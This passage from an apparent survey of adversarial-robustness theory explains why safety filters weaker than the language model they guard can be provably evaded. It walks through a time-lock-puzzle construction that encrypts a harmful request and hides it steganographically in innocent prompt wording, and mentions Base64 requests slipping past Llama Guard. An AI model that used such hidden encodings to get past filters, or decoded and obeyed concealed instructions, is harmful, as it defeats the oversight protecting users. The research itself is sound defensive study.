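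The same defender rules out a transferable attack, because it can answer anything an attacker of this size sends. No fixed defence exists, because the attacker can always find an input that a fixed model can't answer. Gluch and colleagues note that their construction can't produce such a gap for ordinary classification, where a defender could use the extra computation in the detector and flag disagreements. They leave open whether some classification task has neither an attack nor a defence below the quadratic gap, and whether every generative task has one or the other when the advantage is larger.

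They present the result as formal support for experiments by Zaremba and colleagues, in which language models that reasoned for longer resisted many kinds of attack better. There were exceptions, such as when an attacker could make the model reason less or divert its reasoning. The link is also fairly loose, because the defender in the constructed task does a separate calculation with a checkable result, without using the trained model, whereas a reasoning model uses the same trained parameters for longer and may repeat its mistakes.

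### Filters weaker than the model they protect

The detectors that companies place in front of language models usually have much less computing power than the models themselves. A detector that needed as much would double the cost, and an operator who trusted it might as well use it in place of the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make detection impossible. For any source of varied, innocent prompts, the paper constructs a language model and a way of writing harmful prompts for it that no detector much faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones.

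The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a set amount of time to solve but very little time to create. The solver has to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. For example, if n = 77 and the starting number is 2, squaring ten times gives the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, find that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes only a moment, while everyone else has to do every squaring.

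The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request, producing a string of bits that looks random. The innocent prompt generator normally chooses each word at random according to its probabilities. To hide the string, the attacker runs the generator but uses the bits to make those choices. If two next words are equally likely, for example, a 0 selects one and a 1 selects the other. The resulting prompt reads like any other from that generator. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell that the prompt contains one.

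The prompt's wording has to encode the hidden string. With a 2,048-bit n, the puzzle is thousands of bits long, so at one bit per word the prompt would be thousands of words long. A filter that rewrites prompts would also scramble the string unless the attacker hides it in a way that survives rewording. Ball and colleagues extend their result to rewriting filters, but only if there is a text watermark that survives every edit the filter can make.

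The theorem also needs a target model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived, but reply that attacks which once looked artificial to cryptographers have later caused real losses. They also prove versions in which the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key. In these versions, the attack gets past every filter that runs in polynomial time, even one more powerful than the model, but the model must still cooperate with the attacker.

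The proofs concern filters that have no access to the model's internals. Several of the detectors described earlier read the model's activations after the model has already decoded the request. The theorem leaves open whether such a detector would recognise the request.

### Real images and prompts

Photographs contain nothing like the encrypted bit in the examples. A person can still name the object in most adversarial images, whereas nobody without the secret key can find the correct answer in the encryption example. It is unknown whether a computer of realistic size could do what people do on every altered picture, and the theorems don't establish whether a limited defender can protect an image classifier. Image classifiers are also too complex for the guarantees based on VC dimension to be useful in practice.

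Language models come closer to the constructed cases, because a prompt can contain text that the model has to decode, like the Base64 requests that mostly got past Llama Guard. But decoding Base64 takes almost no computation, and a filter can learn to do it or refuse encoded text. A filter would fail permanently only against a code that the target model can break and the filter can't, such as a time-lock puzzle. There is no evident reason why current models would spend billions of steps solving one hidden in the wording of a prompt.

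The formal attack also has to achieve more than the transferred attacks in the rest of the literature. An ordinary transferred attack only needs to mislead one target, and its definition doesn't require it to be hard to detect. A formal attack must mislead every defender within the limit and escape every test they could run, so one good defender within the limit is enough to show that an attack falls short. For example, Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged the suffixes sent to Falcon 96 percentage points more often than ordinary prompts, while the definition would allow almost no difference. PubDef's results on CIFAR-10 likewise mean that none of the attacks from public models could force an error rate above 11.4% on every defender.

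A service can be unsafe even when no formal transferable attack exists. Gluch and colleagues point out that the absence of such an attack means only that each attacker fails against some defender, possibly a different one for each attacker. An operator has to choose a detector before knowing who will attack, so the one in use may be wrong for the input that arrives.
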